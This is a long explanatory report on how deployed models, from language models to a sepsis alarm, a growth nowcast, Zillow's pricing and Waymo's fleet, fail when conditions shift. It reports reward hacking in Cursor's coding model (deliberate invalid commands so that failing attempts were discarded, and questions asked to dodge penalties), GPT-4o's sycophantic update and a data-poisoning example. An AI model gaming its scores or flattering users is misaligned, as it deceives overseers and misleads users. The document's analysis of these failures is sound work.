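Developers can instead train a language model further on recent text. The main concern is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the model learned before. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued training six open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on web pages collected after each model's original data ended. Five improved on questions about later news, and five on questions about earlier news. Average scores on 13 standard tests hardly changed. One likely reason is that most of the web addresses had appeared in earlier collections, so the new training repeated much of the old material.

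Many individual answers changed in ways the averages don't show. OLMo2-7B gained the most on true-or-false questions about later events. It got 25.3% of the questions right that it had previously got wrong, but got 13.1% wrong that it had previously got right. Some of these changes were probably luck, since a guess is right half the time.

Adding isolated facts one by one is harder. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 20 invented facts in sequence. After the last fact, the model correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first 19 if the training data merely repeated each fact, and 46% if the data restated each fact in varied ways. How well the model retained an early fact depended mainly on how the researchers trained it on the later ones. The original model answered 91% of questions correctly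 when the fact was in its prompt, although the marking was more lenient.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports a similar loss in a model trained on four batches of 500 facts. After the fourth batch, the model retained 31% of its recall of the first. Forgetting may not be the only problem. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* that each update also changes how well the model can learn from later ones. For a single new rule, such as a changed dose limit, it is currently safer to put the text in the model's prompt than to train the model further. Further training is better suited to broad updates.

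### Learning from users

Some companies continually train deployed models on how people react to them. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, does this with its model Composer. The company collects users' responses to the current version, converts them into scores, adjusts the model's parameters, tests the result and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. In a live comparison, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

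Coding suits this method because users usually react within an hour of an edit. Even so, the model learned to raise its score without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded any attempt that contained an invalid command, so the model began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. In both cases, the developers could change the scoring only after they noticed the behavior.

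*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) shows how continued training after deployment can fail over time. Small language models did shopping and customer-service tasks for simulated users by day, and each night they trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. The 127 runs lasted between two weeks and a year. When the model judged its own work, it improved and then declined.

The results were no better when the judge misread users. One judge counted polite remarks from users who had given up as success, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night's training. A stricter judge, which learned only from clear verdicts, kept four of five runs close to the performance of runs whose judge knew the true outcomes, but only for about two weeks. Clear verdicts were scarce, and by day 60 performance had fallen to the level of the self-judging model.

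In the customer-service tasks, customers could not see whether the model had done the work. The judge interpreted their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the model. Interpreting feedback better cannot recover information that the user never had. A hospital that trained a model on patients' satisfaction with a diagnosis would have the same problem.

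### When the correction does the damage

An update can make a model fail on cases it used to get right, even if it improves the model on average. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studied five updates of small open models released between 2023 and 2025. On a difficult multiple-choice test, the new versions missed 25% to 29% of the questions the old versions had answered correctly, although average accuracy rose in four of the five updates. Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, and on simple arithmetic problems one update lost only 2.6%. Still, a doctor who has learned when to trust the old version can't assume that the new one will be reliable in the same cases.

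Keeping the old version of a model as a backup does not reliably raise accuracy. Sheng and Lu sent the 10% of questions that looked riskiest back to the old model. This clearly raised accuracy in only one of three examples, because the old model also got some questions wrong that the new one would have got right.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a harmful update to GPT-4o, which the company began releasing on April 24, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The model did well on standard tests and users in a small trial liked it, so OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt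 it was slightly off.

The trial was not an independent check, because it also relied partly on user approval. OpenAI recognised the problem within three days of starting the release, changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. Restoring a previous version works when the update is at fault, but it does not help a lender whose old model the recession has made obsolete.

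Outsiders can change a system that learns from its surroundings by deliberately feeding it false or misleading data, which is called data poisoning. Suppose a lender estimates the default rate in a group from its last 600 loans, and honest borrowers default 10% of the time. A fraud ring takes out 200 small loans and repays every one. The estimate falls to 6.7%, and the lender approves larger loans that the ring never intends to repay. If the lender adapted faster by using only the last 60 loans, the ring would need only 20 small loans to have the same effect.

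Adaptive conformal inference has a similar weakness. Anyone who could supply a long run of easy cases could narrow its ranges, as the 50 calm days did, and then cause a week of misses. An attacker doesn't need access to the training of a language model that reads the web, since a false page may be enough. For this reason, Hu and colleagues included fabricated claims and old claims with new dates in a second test. They found that tests made up mostly of outdated pages substantially underestimate the difficulty of the task.

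An organisation can limit how much any one data source can change the model, and can test each update on records that outsiders could not have influenced. But those records usually predate the change in conditions. A sudden recession and a poisoning attack both produce data that contradicts earlier records, so a filter strict enough to stop the attack will also delay the model's response to the recession.

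## What happened to deployed models when conditions changed suddenly

An organisation can usually switch off a model that has stopped working much sooner than it can repair it. Even so, the University of Michigan's hospital took more than three weeks to pause a sepsis alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the New York Fed took about 18 months to suspend a growth forecast. Waymo took about six hours to withdraw its cars during a power cut, and by then emergency dispatchers had been phoning the company for nearly three hours.

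### A sepsis alarm during COVID-19

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an electronic health records supplier, released a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of developing sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model updates each patient's score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. It selects which patients nurses and doctors should check, but does not recommend treatment.

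Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted sepsis alerts before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case. Three weeks before that case, the 24 hospitals together had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day, and the share of patients with an alert had risen from 9% to 21%.

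Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but that alone can't explain the rise in the share of patients who set off alerts. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the share would have risen only to 14%. The hospitals also had 410 more alerts a day than before, so some of the patients who were there must have matched the model's criteria for sepsis more closely.

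Nurses at the University of Michigan reported getting too many alerts, and the hospital paused the model between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. According to Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*, the hospital's committee for clinical AI made the decision. A CUSUM monitor on the alert rate could probably have raised the alarm sooner. The hospitals' average alert rate rose from 9% to 15% by the third week. With one false alarm allowed per 10,000 records, the detection formula estimates that the monitor would need about 490 daily patient records to detect that rise. A hospital with 500 patients collects that many in a day, but detection would take longer in practice because many of the same patients are counted again the next day.

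Such a monitor could not have shown whether the alerts were wrong. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy either, so their study does not prove that the model got worse. Some of the alerts may have been accurate, since more than a quarter of the new patients in hospital during the first wave went to intensive care or died. Even an accurate alert could be unhelpful, though, because hospitals had built their sepsis procedures around bacterial infections.

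The Epic Sepsis Model was already weak before the pandemic. It missed two-thirds of sepsis cases among patients hospitalized in 2018 and 2019. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports an AUC of 0.63 for those patients, where 0.5 is no better than chance. People often cite the missed cases as evidence that the model failed during the pandemic, and Digital Health Insights makes the same link. The pandemic did make the model's weakness harder to tolerate by adding to the staff's workload.

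Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on the same patients in four health systems, each of which had tuned the new one to its own records. The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, though, only 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged developed sepsis. Michigan had stopped the alerts within a month, but the replacement took about two years to arrive, and more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

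### The New York Fed's growth estimate

Official figures for American economic growth come out once a quarter, after a delay. In 2016 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York began publishing a weekly "nowcast", an estimate of growth in the current quarter based on more recent data. Policymakers and investors can use the nowcast to help them make decisions, but it doesn't make any itself.

The New York Fed's model assumes that many economic indicators move together because a few common influences affect them all. It estimates from past data how closely each indicator follows those influences. Almuzara, Baker and colleagues (2023) explain in *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* that the pandemic's extreme swings made the model difficult to estimate.

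A single extreme month can dominate a model's estimates. Suppose, as a simplified example, that an indicator usually moves by one point a month and then moves by 20. Standard methods weight each surprise by its square, so that month counts as much as 400 ordinary months, or 33 years of data. The estimates then mostly reflect the pandemic, even after the economy has started to recover.

The bank's own economists identified the problem but did not suspend the nowcast until September 2021, about 18 months after the pandemic reached the United States. In a notice reproduced in investingLive's *New York Fed suspends GDP Nowcast model* (2021), they blamed uncertainty about the pandemic and volatile data. investingLive suspected that the next estimate would have been much lower than the previous week's 3.8%, but gave no evidence. McGeever noted in Reuters that other major institutions had not suspended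 their forecasts.

The repair took two more years, and the New York Fed (2023) relaunched the nowcast on September 8, 2023. Liberty Street Economics, the bank's research blog, describes the new version as better at handling volatile data. Finadium's *New York Fed relaunches "nowcast" model for economic indicators* describes a new feature that allows volatility to change over time. In the example above, a model that detected that the indicator was temporarily 20 times as volatile would divide the extreme month's weight by 400, so that month would count as one ordinary month. Another feature identifies unusual single observations as they arrive.

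The New York Fed was still publishing the relaunched nowcast in August 2026, according to its *Applied Macroeconomics & Econometrics Center (AMEC)* page. The nowcast has not yet been tested by another collapse like that of 2020. The bank could wait for a better model because policymakers had other forecasts in the meantime. A hospital or a lender can't put off its decisions for two years, so it needs another way to make them as soon as it switches the model off.

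### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018 through a business called Zillow Offers. A model estimated what each house would sell for several months later. Zillow based its offer on this estimate, renovated the house and tried to resell it at a small profit. A small error in the estimate could therefore cause a loss. A company that hopes to make 2% on a $400,000 house expects to earn $8,000, but if the forecast is 5% too high, it gets $20,000 less than it planned.

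House prices rose unusually fast in the first half of 2021, then more slowly. Zillow reported in its November 2, 2021 letter to shareholders that it had bought 9,680 houses between July and September and sold only 3,032. It had paid more for many of its houses than it now expected to sell them for, so it wrote down their value by $304 million. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the following quarter, mainly on houses it had already agreed to buy.

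Zillow discovered the error by comparing what it had paid for houses with its newer estimates of their resale prices. In mid-October it stopped signing contracts to buy houses, although it blamed a backlog of renovations at the time. About two weeks later its chief executive, Rich Barton, announced that Zillow would close the business and cut its staff by a quarter. Zillow's managers acted within weeks of the end of the quarter, but the company had been buying about 105 houses a day during that quarter, and correcting the forecast could not undo those purchases.

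People still disagree about whether the forecast or the business was at fault. Barton blamed the forecast, saying house prices had proved far less predictable than the company expected. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2021 that Zillow had deliberately raised its offers that year to win more houses, and shareholders made similar allegations in a lawsuit. Zillow's larger rival Opendoor faced the same market and kept buying, which suggests Zillow's own choices made its losses worse. But Opendoor lost $928 million in one quarter of 2022, when higher mortgage rates pushed prices down, so it had not solved the forecasting problem either.

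The two explanations are also hard to separate, because owners choose which offers to accept. Suppose a model overvalues half of all houses by 5% and undervalues the other half by 5%. If owners accept 80% of the high offers and 20% of the low ones, the buyer overpays by an average of 3%. A company can therefore lose money even if its forecast is accurate on average, and it loses more if it raises every offer to buy more houses. The evidence fits a combination of the two explanations, in which the forecast was unreliable and Zillow bought more houses than such a forecast justified.

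### Waymo's cars in a power cut

Waymo's software decides when its robotaxis cross an intersection. If the traffic lights are dark, the software treats the intersection as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requests confirmation from a remote employee that it is safe to go, and the car waits for the reply. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco.

Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to its state regulator that its cars detected the first dark traffic signals at about noon and had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and restored it in most of the city the next day.

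The driving software handled most intersections well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops had ordinary causes such as congestion, and over 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. The SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, reported at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve the car.

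The weak point was the fallback, in which cars sent requests to remote staff. Each request was a sensible precaution, and staff could answer promptly as long as requests came from different places at different times. A power cut makes many cars send the same request at once. Suppose 20 assistants can each answer one request a minute. Cars hardly wait when 15 requests arrive each minute, but at 25 the queue grows by five every minute, and a car that joins after half an hour waits more than seven minutes.

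Waymo has not made its ratio of remote staff to cars public, and it would not give the figure to San Francisco's supervisors. The company had about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports a fleet of more than 2,500 cars across several cities. Waymo acknowledged that it had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment and had not yet adapted them to its current scale.

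According to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the first firefighters to reach the burning substation, at 2:20 p.m., found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to spend time moving it so that other units could get through. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. arrived 40 minutes late because a disabled car was in its way. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

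The mayor eventually texted Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine. He sent the message, which Mass Transit (2026) quotes, at 5:46 p.m., nine minutes before the suspension. During an earlier emergency, on June 8, 2025, dispatchers had called Waymo's hotline five times without getting an effective response, and the mayor had to text the company then too.

The SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and considers this count too low. Incidents peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Switching off a fleet of cars takes longer than switching off a hospital alarm because the cars still have to finish their trips and find parking on crowded streets.

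Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask for help less often. These changes should help in the next power cut, but they would help less in a different kind of emergency. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, told Reuters that the government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. That would cost more, but the extra staff could deal with unforeseen problems.

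Later events suggest that Waymo does better when it can anticipate a disruption, though anticipation is not always enough. When heavy rain flooded San Francisco on November 18, 2026, the company had already tracked the storm and reduced its fleet, and it paused service at about 11 a.m., as The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* reports. Two cars still got stuck. July 4 fireworks are also predictable, yet The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* describes cars that ran out of power in the traffic afterwards and had to be towed.

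### When the stored record is wrong

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American missile struck a girls' school in Minab. *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?* (Santoro, 2026) puts the death toll at 165, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. American forces were using Maven, a Palantir system that uses AI to help select targets. Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

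It is not publicly known what any model decided in this case. According to Santoro, a preliminary military investigation traced the strike to a Defense Intelligence Agency database that wrongly listed the school as a military facility. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) described press reports that cited American officials and blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, so any account of the causes is provisional. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

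If the preliminary account is right, conditions had not changed quickly. The school had been separate from the neighbouring military compound for at least a decade, and the compound's guard posts had been gone for years. The military had plenty of time to update the record, but nobody did, and the error came to light only after the strike.

A faster model would have read the same entry and recommended the same target sooner. Santoro argues that a person consulting the database would have reached the same conclusion. That is true if the database was their only source, but someone who also had a recent photograph of the site and time to study it might have noticed the school. Selecting 1,000 targets in 24 hours means one every 86 seconds, which leaves less time to check each one, even with many analysts working in parallel.

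AI could still be useful for comparing old database entries with recent satellite images and listing those that no longer match, which people could then check before any fighting began. The military could also refuse to strike a target whose record nobody had confirmed within a set period. Both measures would improve the records, while a faster targeting model increases the number of decisions that depend on them.

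### A success: hurricane forecasts

AI models have made hurricane forecasts substantially better. The US National Hurricane Center has used them since June 2025. In that year's Atlantic season, Google DeepMind's five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by an average of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the US government's main global weather model, according to preliminary figures from Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami.

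DeepMind's model continued to do well in 2026. Through September 6, its five-day forecasts of storms' paths were up to 30% better than the center's official ones, the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026). Its forecasts of storm strength were about as good as the official ones. On average, the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day ones, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026).

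Weather changes much faster than house prices, but the physical laws governing it stay the same. Records of how storms developed decades ago are therefore still useful for training, whereas equally old records of borrowers may not be. Storms also don't respond to forecasts, and the center can compare every forecast with the storm's actual path within about five days. If a model began to fail, forecasters would soon know and could rely more on the others.

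The main remaining danger is a storm unlike any in the training data. Sun and colleagues tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They trained copies of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on data with no storms in Categories 3 to 5, then used them to forecast Category 5 storms, the strongest kind. The forecasts were consistently too weak, reaching only about Category 2. People who relied on such a forecast could stay at home when they should evacuate.

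The copies of FourCastNet did much better when Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from the training data for only one ocean. They could apply what they had learned about strong storms in other oceans, because the physics is the same everywhere. This is encouraging for a coast that has never had a Category 5 hurricane, but it would not help with a storm stronger than any on record. Newer models may do better than FourCastNet, but good average scores can't show whether they do, because the most extreme storms are too rare to affect the average much.

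### How fast models decay, and for whom

Many models decline without any sudden event. Articles about this often claim that 91% of models degrade, a figure from Vela, Sharp and colleagues' *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022). They applied four common types of model to 32 datasets, 128 combinations in all. For each combination, they simulated 20,000 deployments, training the model on one year of data and testing it at a random later date without retraining. They reported "temporal model degradation" in 91% of the combinations.

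The 91% is not the share of deployed models that fail, because none of the models was in real use and many organisations would have retrained theirs. Vela and colleagues also did not state how much worse a model had to get to count as degraded. The 91% therefore covers everything from a slow rise in error to a sudden collapse, and some of the errors rose and fell with the seasons.

The sample is also less varied than it appears. Fifteen of the datasets record flight delays at different American airports, 11 record share prices, four record patients' waiting times at different clinics of one hospital, and two record the weather in Basel. The same storms and airlines affect many airports, and share prices tend to move together, so the 32 datasets are closer to four separate pieces of evidence. But Vela and colleagues chose data without abrupt changes, so the models might have done worse on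 a sample that included a pandemic or a financial crisis.

One study found that models can lose accuracy at very different rates on the same data. On one dataset, a neural network worked well for about a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a simple linear model stayed accurate for several years. An organisation can run the same test on its own records before choosing a model.

Studies of single models better show how large the decline can be. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* trained a sepsis model on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested it on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, about 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from 2008 to 2010. This loss was noticeable but modest for a model about nine years out of date, and the sepsis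 alerts in the 24 hospitals changed far more in three weeks.

Average accuracy can also hide large losses in particular groups. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that searches for groups in which accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen amount. It uses one part of the data to find a group that seems badly affected and another part to test whether the loss could be due to chance.

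Researchers took a model that an academic hospital used to predict which patients would return unexpectedly, and tested it at a hospital that mainly serves poorer patients. Its average accuracy fell by 6.1%, but in a group that made up 42% of patients, it fell by 15.4%. Average accuracy for the other patients must therefore have fallen little or not at all. The decline was partly due to the two hospitals counting earlier emergency visits differently. After the researchers corrected the count, changes in the mix of patients no longer caused a significant loss of accuracy in any group.

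A second model predicted who had public health insurance. It was trained on people in Nebraska and tested on people in Louisiana, where its accuracy fell by 13.7% on average and by 19.4% in about half the population. Both examples compare places rather than dates, so they don't measure how quickly a model becomes less accurate.

Retraining can shift a model's poor performance from one group to another. When Singh and colleagues retrained the insurance model for everyone, its overall AUC rose from 0.69 to 0.73, but its AUC in one group was only 0.42, a very uncertain figure because the group was small. Updating the model only for the people it had been failing, and only with the demographic details that had caused the problem, raised the overall AUC to 0.75 and gave an AUC of 0.66 in the group that the general retraining had harmed.

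## Why information ages on the way to a central decision-maker

Updating a model only for the people it was failing, as Singh and colleagues did, still leaves one organisation deciding for everyone. Each hospital, branch or factory could instead decide for itself. The usual argument for local decisions is that people on the spot have tacit knowledge, which they can't fully put into words or data. But even if AI could turn all of that knowledge into data, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect, combining reports from many places would still take time, so the office that combines the most reports would have to use the oldest information. *Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, by the economist Timothy Van Zandt, finds that this delay can favour local decisions even when sending information costs nothing.

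Friedrich Hayek made a related point in 1940, criticizing economists whose planning procedures assumed that conditions stay constant. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1996) quotes his argument that the practical question is which method adjusts faster to daily changes, not which would eventually reach the ideal result.

### Why extra staff can't remove the delay

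Suppose 1,000 shops each report today's demand, and head office needs the total. One clerk adding the reports would need 999 steps. Instead, 500 clerks working at the same time could each add two reports, then 250 of them could add those sums in pairs, and so on. This would take ten rounds, and hiring more clerks would not make it faster. Ten shops would need only four rounds.

In general, the time needed to combine n reports grows at least as fast as the logarithm of n, however many people share the work. Delegating the reading can even leave a manager less well informed, because reading a subordinate's report takes time that could be spent reading current data. Van Zandt and Radner compare this to choosing between today's newspaper and a colleague's summary of the last five days' news. When conditions change very quickly, today's paper may be more useful.

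### The cost of old information

Van Zandt (2002), in *Structure and Returns to Scale of Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, works out what the delay costs an organisation that divides a resource, such as money or stock, among shops whose needs keep changing. Each office combines the reports from below and passes the result up. It then receives a budget from above and divides it among the shops or offices directly below it, whose number is called its span. The value of an office is the gain compared with dividing the resource without any information:

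value of an office = s² · (span − 1) · b^L

- s² measures how much the shops' needs vary, and so how much there is to gain by moving resources between them.
- The formula subtracts one from the span because an office with a single shop below it has nothing to divide.
- b, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well old information still predicts the present. At b = 0.9, information loses a tenth of its remaining value in each period.
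- L is the age of the information when the office uses it.

The age depends on the office's tier (1 for offices directly above the shops, 2 for the next level up) and on how many shops are below it in all:

L = m · (a · tier + ln(shops below))

Here m is the time a manager needs for one task, and a is the work each tier adds regardless of size, such as passing budgets down. The logarithm comes from combining the reports.

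In an example with 1,000 shops, s², m and a all equal 1, there are no wages, and b = 0.9. If one central office deals with every shop directly, its information is 1 + ln 1,000 = 7.9 periods old. It is worth 999 × 0.9^7.9, or about 434, compared with 999 without the delay.

An alternative is to put 100 local offices, with ten shops each, under a head office. A local office's information is only 3.3 periods old, so the 100 offices are worth about 636 together. The head office only divides the resource among the local offices. Its information is 8.9 periods old, one period older than the single central office's, because the extra tier adds work. The head office is still worth another 39, for a total of about 674.

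| Conditions | One central office | 100 local offices and a head office |
|---|---|---|
| Slow change (b = 0.99) | 923 | 961 |
| Faster change (b = 0.9) | 434 | 674 |
| Very fast change (b = 0.5) | 4 | 91 |
| Very fast change, processing ten times faster (b = 0.5, m = 0.1) | 577 | 769 |

Local offices have only a small advantage when conditions change slowly. When conditions change very fast (b = 0.5), they are worth over 20 times as much as the central office, but their own value has still fallen by more than 90%, from 999 to 91.

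### Faster change against faster processing

Van Zandt concludes that faster change favours smaller organisations that leave more decisions to lower levels, while faster processing favours larger and more centralised ones. For example, with the same 1,000 shops and two levels of offices, the best number of shops per local office in his equations is about seven when change is slow (b = 0.99), but two or three when it is fast (b = 0.5). Making processing ten times faster at b = 0.5 raises the best number to six.

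Wages determine whether a head office is worth having. Suppose an office costs 0.05 for each shop or office directly below it, so that the head office costs 5. At b = 0.9 the head office adds 39, well above its cost. At b = 0.5 it adds only 0.2, and the organisation would do better as 100 independent businesses. If managers then worked ten times faster for the same hourly wage, the head office would be worth having again, because it would cost 0.5 and add 53.

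AI could move the results in either direction, because it can speed up both processing and change. Without wages, the results depend only on b^m, which combines the two speeds. If processing became ten times faster but information also went out of date ten times faster, the values in the last row of the table would fall back to 4 and 91. Van Zandt wrote in 2002 that faster information processing also makes each firm's competitive environment change more rapidly. A retailer that uses AI to reset its prices every hour gains little if its rivals do the same.

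A faster computer doesn't necessarily make m much smaller either. A computer can add 1,000 figures almost instantly, so most of the delay in an automated system may come from collecting the figures, checking them and getting a change approved. The hypothetical lender's four weeks of retraining and testing would be part of this delay.

### What the model leaves out

Some delays affect every office equally. If every office saw the shops' needs ten periods late, every value in the first three rows of the table would shrink by the same factor, b^10, and the local offices' relative advantage would not change. Similarly, the lender's branches and its head office all have to wait 12 months to see whether borrowers repay. A branch can react sooner only if it has other information, such as news that a nearby factory is closing.

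Van Zandt also assumes that each shop's needs change independently. A recession affects every branch at once, which gives the centre an advantage that his model excludes. Suppose the lender's 100 loans a week came from ten branches making ten each. Head office could detect the doubling of defaults from about four and a half weeks' worth of completed loans, whereas a single branch would need about 45 weeks' worth. Pooling data is therefore better for detecting market-wide changes, although local control is better for responding to differences between places.

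The model also assumes that local managers want what head office wants. This may make local control look better than it is, since a plant manager might resist closing the plant. Another assumption is that separate organisations cannot coordinate through markets, which makes large organisations look better by ruling out one way to coordinate small ones.

### Decentralised firms in the Great Recession

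Managers have long disagreed about which of these effects matters more in a crisis. When the recession of 1920–21 caused losses in almost every part of the chemical company DuPont, one senior manager wanted to give a single "dictator" full authority, while another wanted each division to adapt to its own conditions. After months of argument among its managers, the company decentralised in September 1921.

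The best evidence comes from *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2021), which measured how much authority plant managers had before the financial crisis, then compared how firms did during it. One dataset covers 1,330 manufacturing firms in ten countries. Interviewers telephoned plant managers in 2006 and asked how much they could invest without head office's approval, and who decided on hiring, new products and sales. The other dataset covers 8,800 American plants, whose managers answered similar questions in 2010 about 2005.

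Aghion and colleagues measured how badly the crisis hit each industry by the change in its exports. In industries where exports fell, sales dropped by about 8% a year at decentralised firms and about 11% at centralised ones. The gap was similar in the ten-country and American data. Where exports had not fallen, decentralised firms did no better. In a separate estimate, each 10% fall in an industry's exports was associated with annual sales growth that was 0.62 percentage points lower at an average firm, but only 0.20 points lower at a firm one standard deviation more decentralised than average.

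Firms choose their own structure, so decentralised firms may have differed in other ways that helped them. Aghion and colleagues tested several rival explanations:

- **Some industries may always suit decentralised firms.** Before the crisis, decentralised firms in the industries that it later hit had no such advantage.
- **Decentralised companies may simply be better companies.** The result held when the researchers compared plants within the same American company. It also held after they allowed for differences in management quality, size and employees' education.
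- **Fear of bankruptcy may have made local managers more cooperative.** Allowing for a firm's financial risk, including its earlier ties to Lehman Brothers, hardly changed the estimate. However, this test used only about 2,000 observations and was imprecise.
- **Coordination between plants may have mattered less in the crisis.** The advantage remained after the researchers allowed for the number of plants a firm had and how widely it had spread them.

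Their explanation is that local information became more valuable because conditions changed faster. The evidence is good but incomplete. Decentralised plants had a larger advantage in industries where firms were adding and dropping products increasingly quickly. Controlling for this turnover reduced the estimated effect of the export shock by about a quarter and left it statistically insignificant, so turbulence probably accounts for part of the advantage. The advantage also came mainly from authority over sales and new products, where local knowledge of customers should help most, and much less from authority over hiring and investment.

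The advantage of decentralisation disappeared after about five years, and by 2012 centralised American plants in the worst-hit industries were recovering faster. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that in many environments decentralisation is not the best arrangement.

Bakonyi and Murakozy (2019), in *Centralization of strategic decisions during the Great Recession*, studied more than 14,000 manufacturing firms in seven European countries and found that firms whose sales fell further tended to centralise. Aghion and colleagues found that harder-hit firms were more likely to decentralise. The two studies agree more on the consequences, because the firms that centralised grew more slowly after the crisis, even allowing for the size of the shock. Hidden problems may have led some of those firms both to centralise and to grow slowly.

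The studies support giving local managers more authority over products and sales when markets become turbulent. But because none of these firms had today's AI at head office, the studies can't show whether a plant manager would now do better than a central model with live data from every plant.

### What earlier technology did to local authority

Past technology has moved authority both toward and away from central decision-makers. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2014) reports that plant managers at American and European manufacturers had more autonomy where they had software that gave them access to the company's data, and less where the company had better data networks. An AI system that helps a plant manager analyse the plant's own data could therefore have the opposite effect on the manager's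 autonomy from one that sends the data to head office. Van Zandt's model can't distinguish these cases, because it gives every office the same processing speed.

Prediction software has so far been associated with more central control. *Predictive Analytics And the Changing Manufacturing Employment Relationship*, by Labro, Lang and Omartian, compared more than 25,000 American plants in 2010 and 2015. Plants that made more use of predictive analytics left fewer decisions to local managers. Stable industries were among the heaviest users, and Van Zandt's model would favour central decisions there. But the study can't establish that the software caused the change, and the software of 2015 was far weaker than today's.

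Teams of AI agents face the same choice. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), central coordination improved results on a financial task by up to 80.8%, but on a web-browsing task the largest gain, 9.2%, came from a team without a central coordinator. The paper attributes the difference to how much the agents benefited from exchanging information. These gains measure how much coordination helps agents get the right answer, but give little indication of how much harm a delay would do.

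### Distance and lost connections

Faster processing can't shorten the time a signal takes to travel. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip to a computer 10,000 kilometres away takes at least a tenth of a second. A car at 100 kilometres an hour moves almost three metres in that time. That delay is too long for emergency braking, though not for choosing a route. A spacecraft landing on Mars has to control itself entirely, because the descent takes about seven minutes and signals between Mars and Earth take 3 to 22 minutes each way.

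On Earth, queues and broken connections often delay information more than distance does. Waymo's cars waited during the San Francisco power cut because too many of them had sent requests for help at once, and shortening the distance would not have helped. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a single central agent as impractical for large systems, partly because of such delays and partly because everything depends on that agent continuing to work.

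A learned model can avoid much of this problem because it is easy to copy. A company can train one model on data from every city and put a copy in each car. Each car can then act on what its own sensors detect without waiting for head office, which it needs only for updates and for coordination with other cars. This arrangement combines pooled data with fast local decisions, but because every car runs the same model, the copies will tend to fail together.

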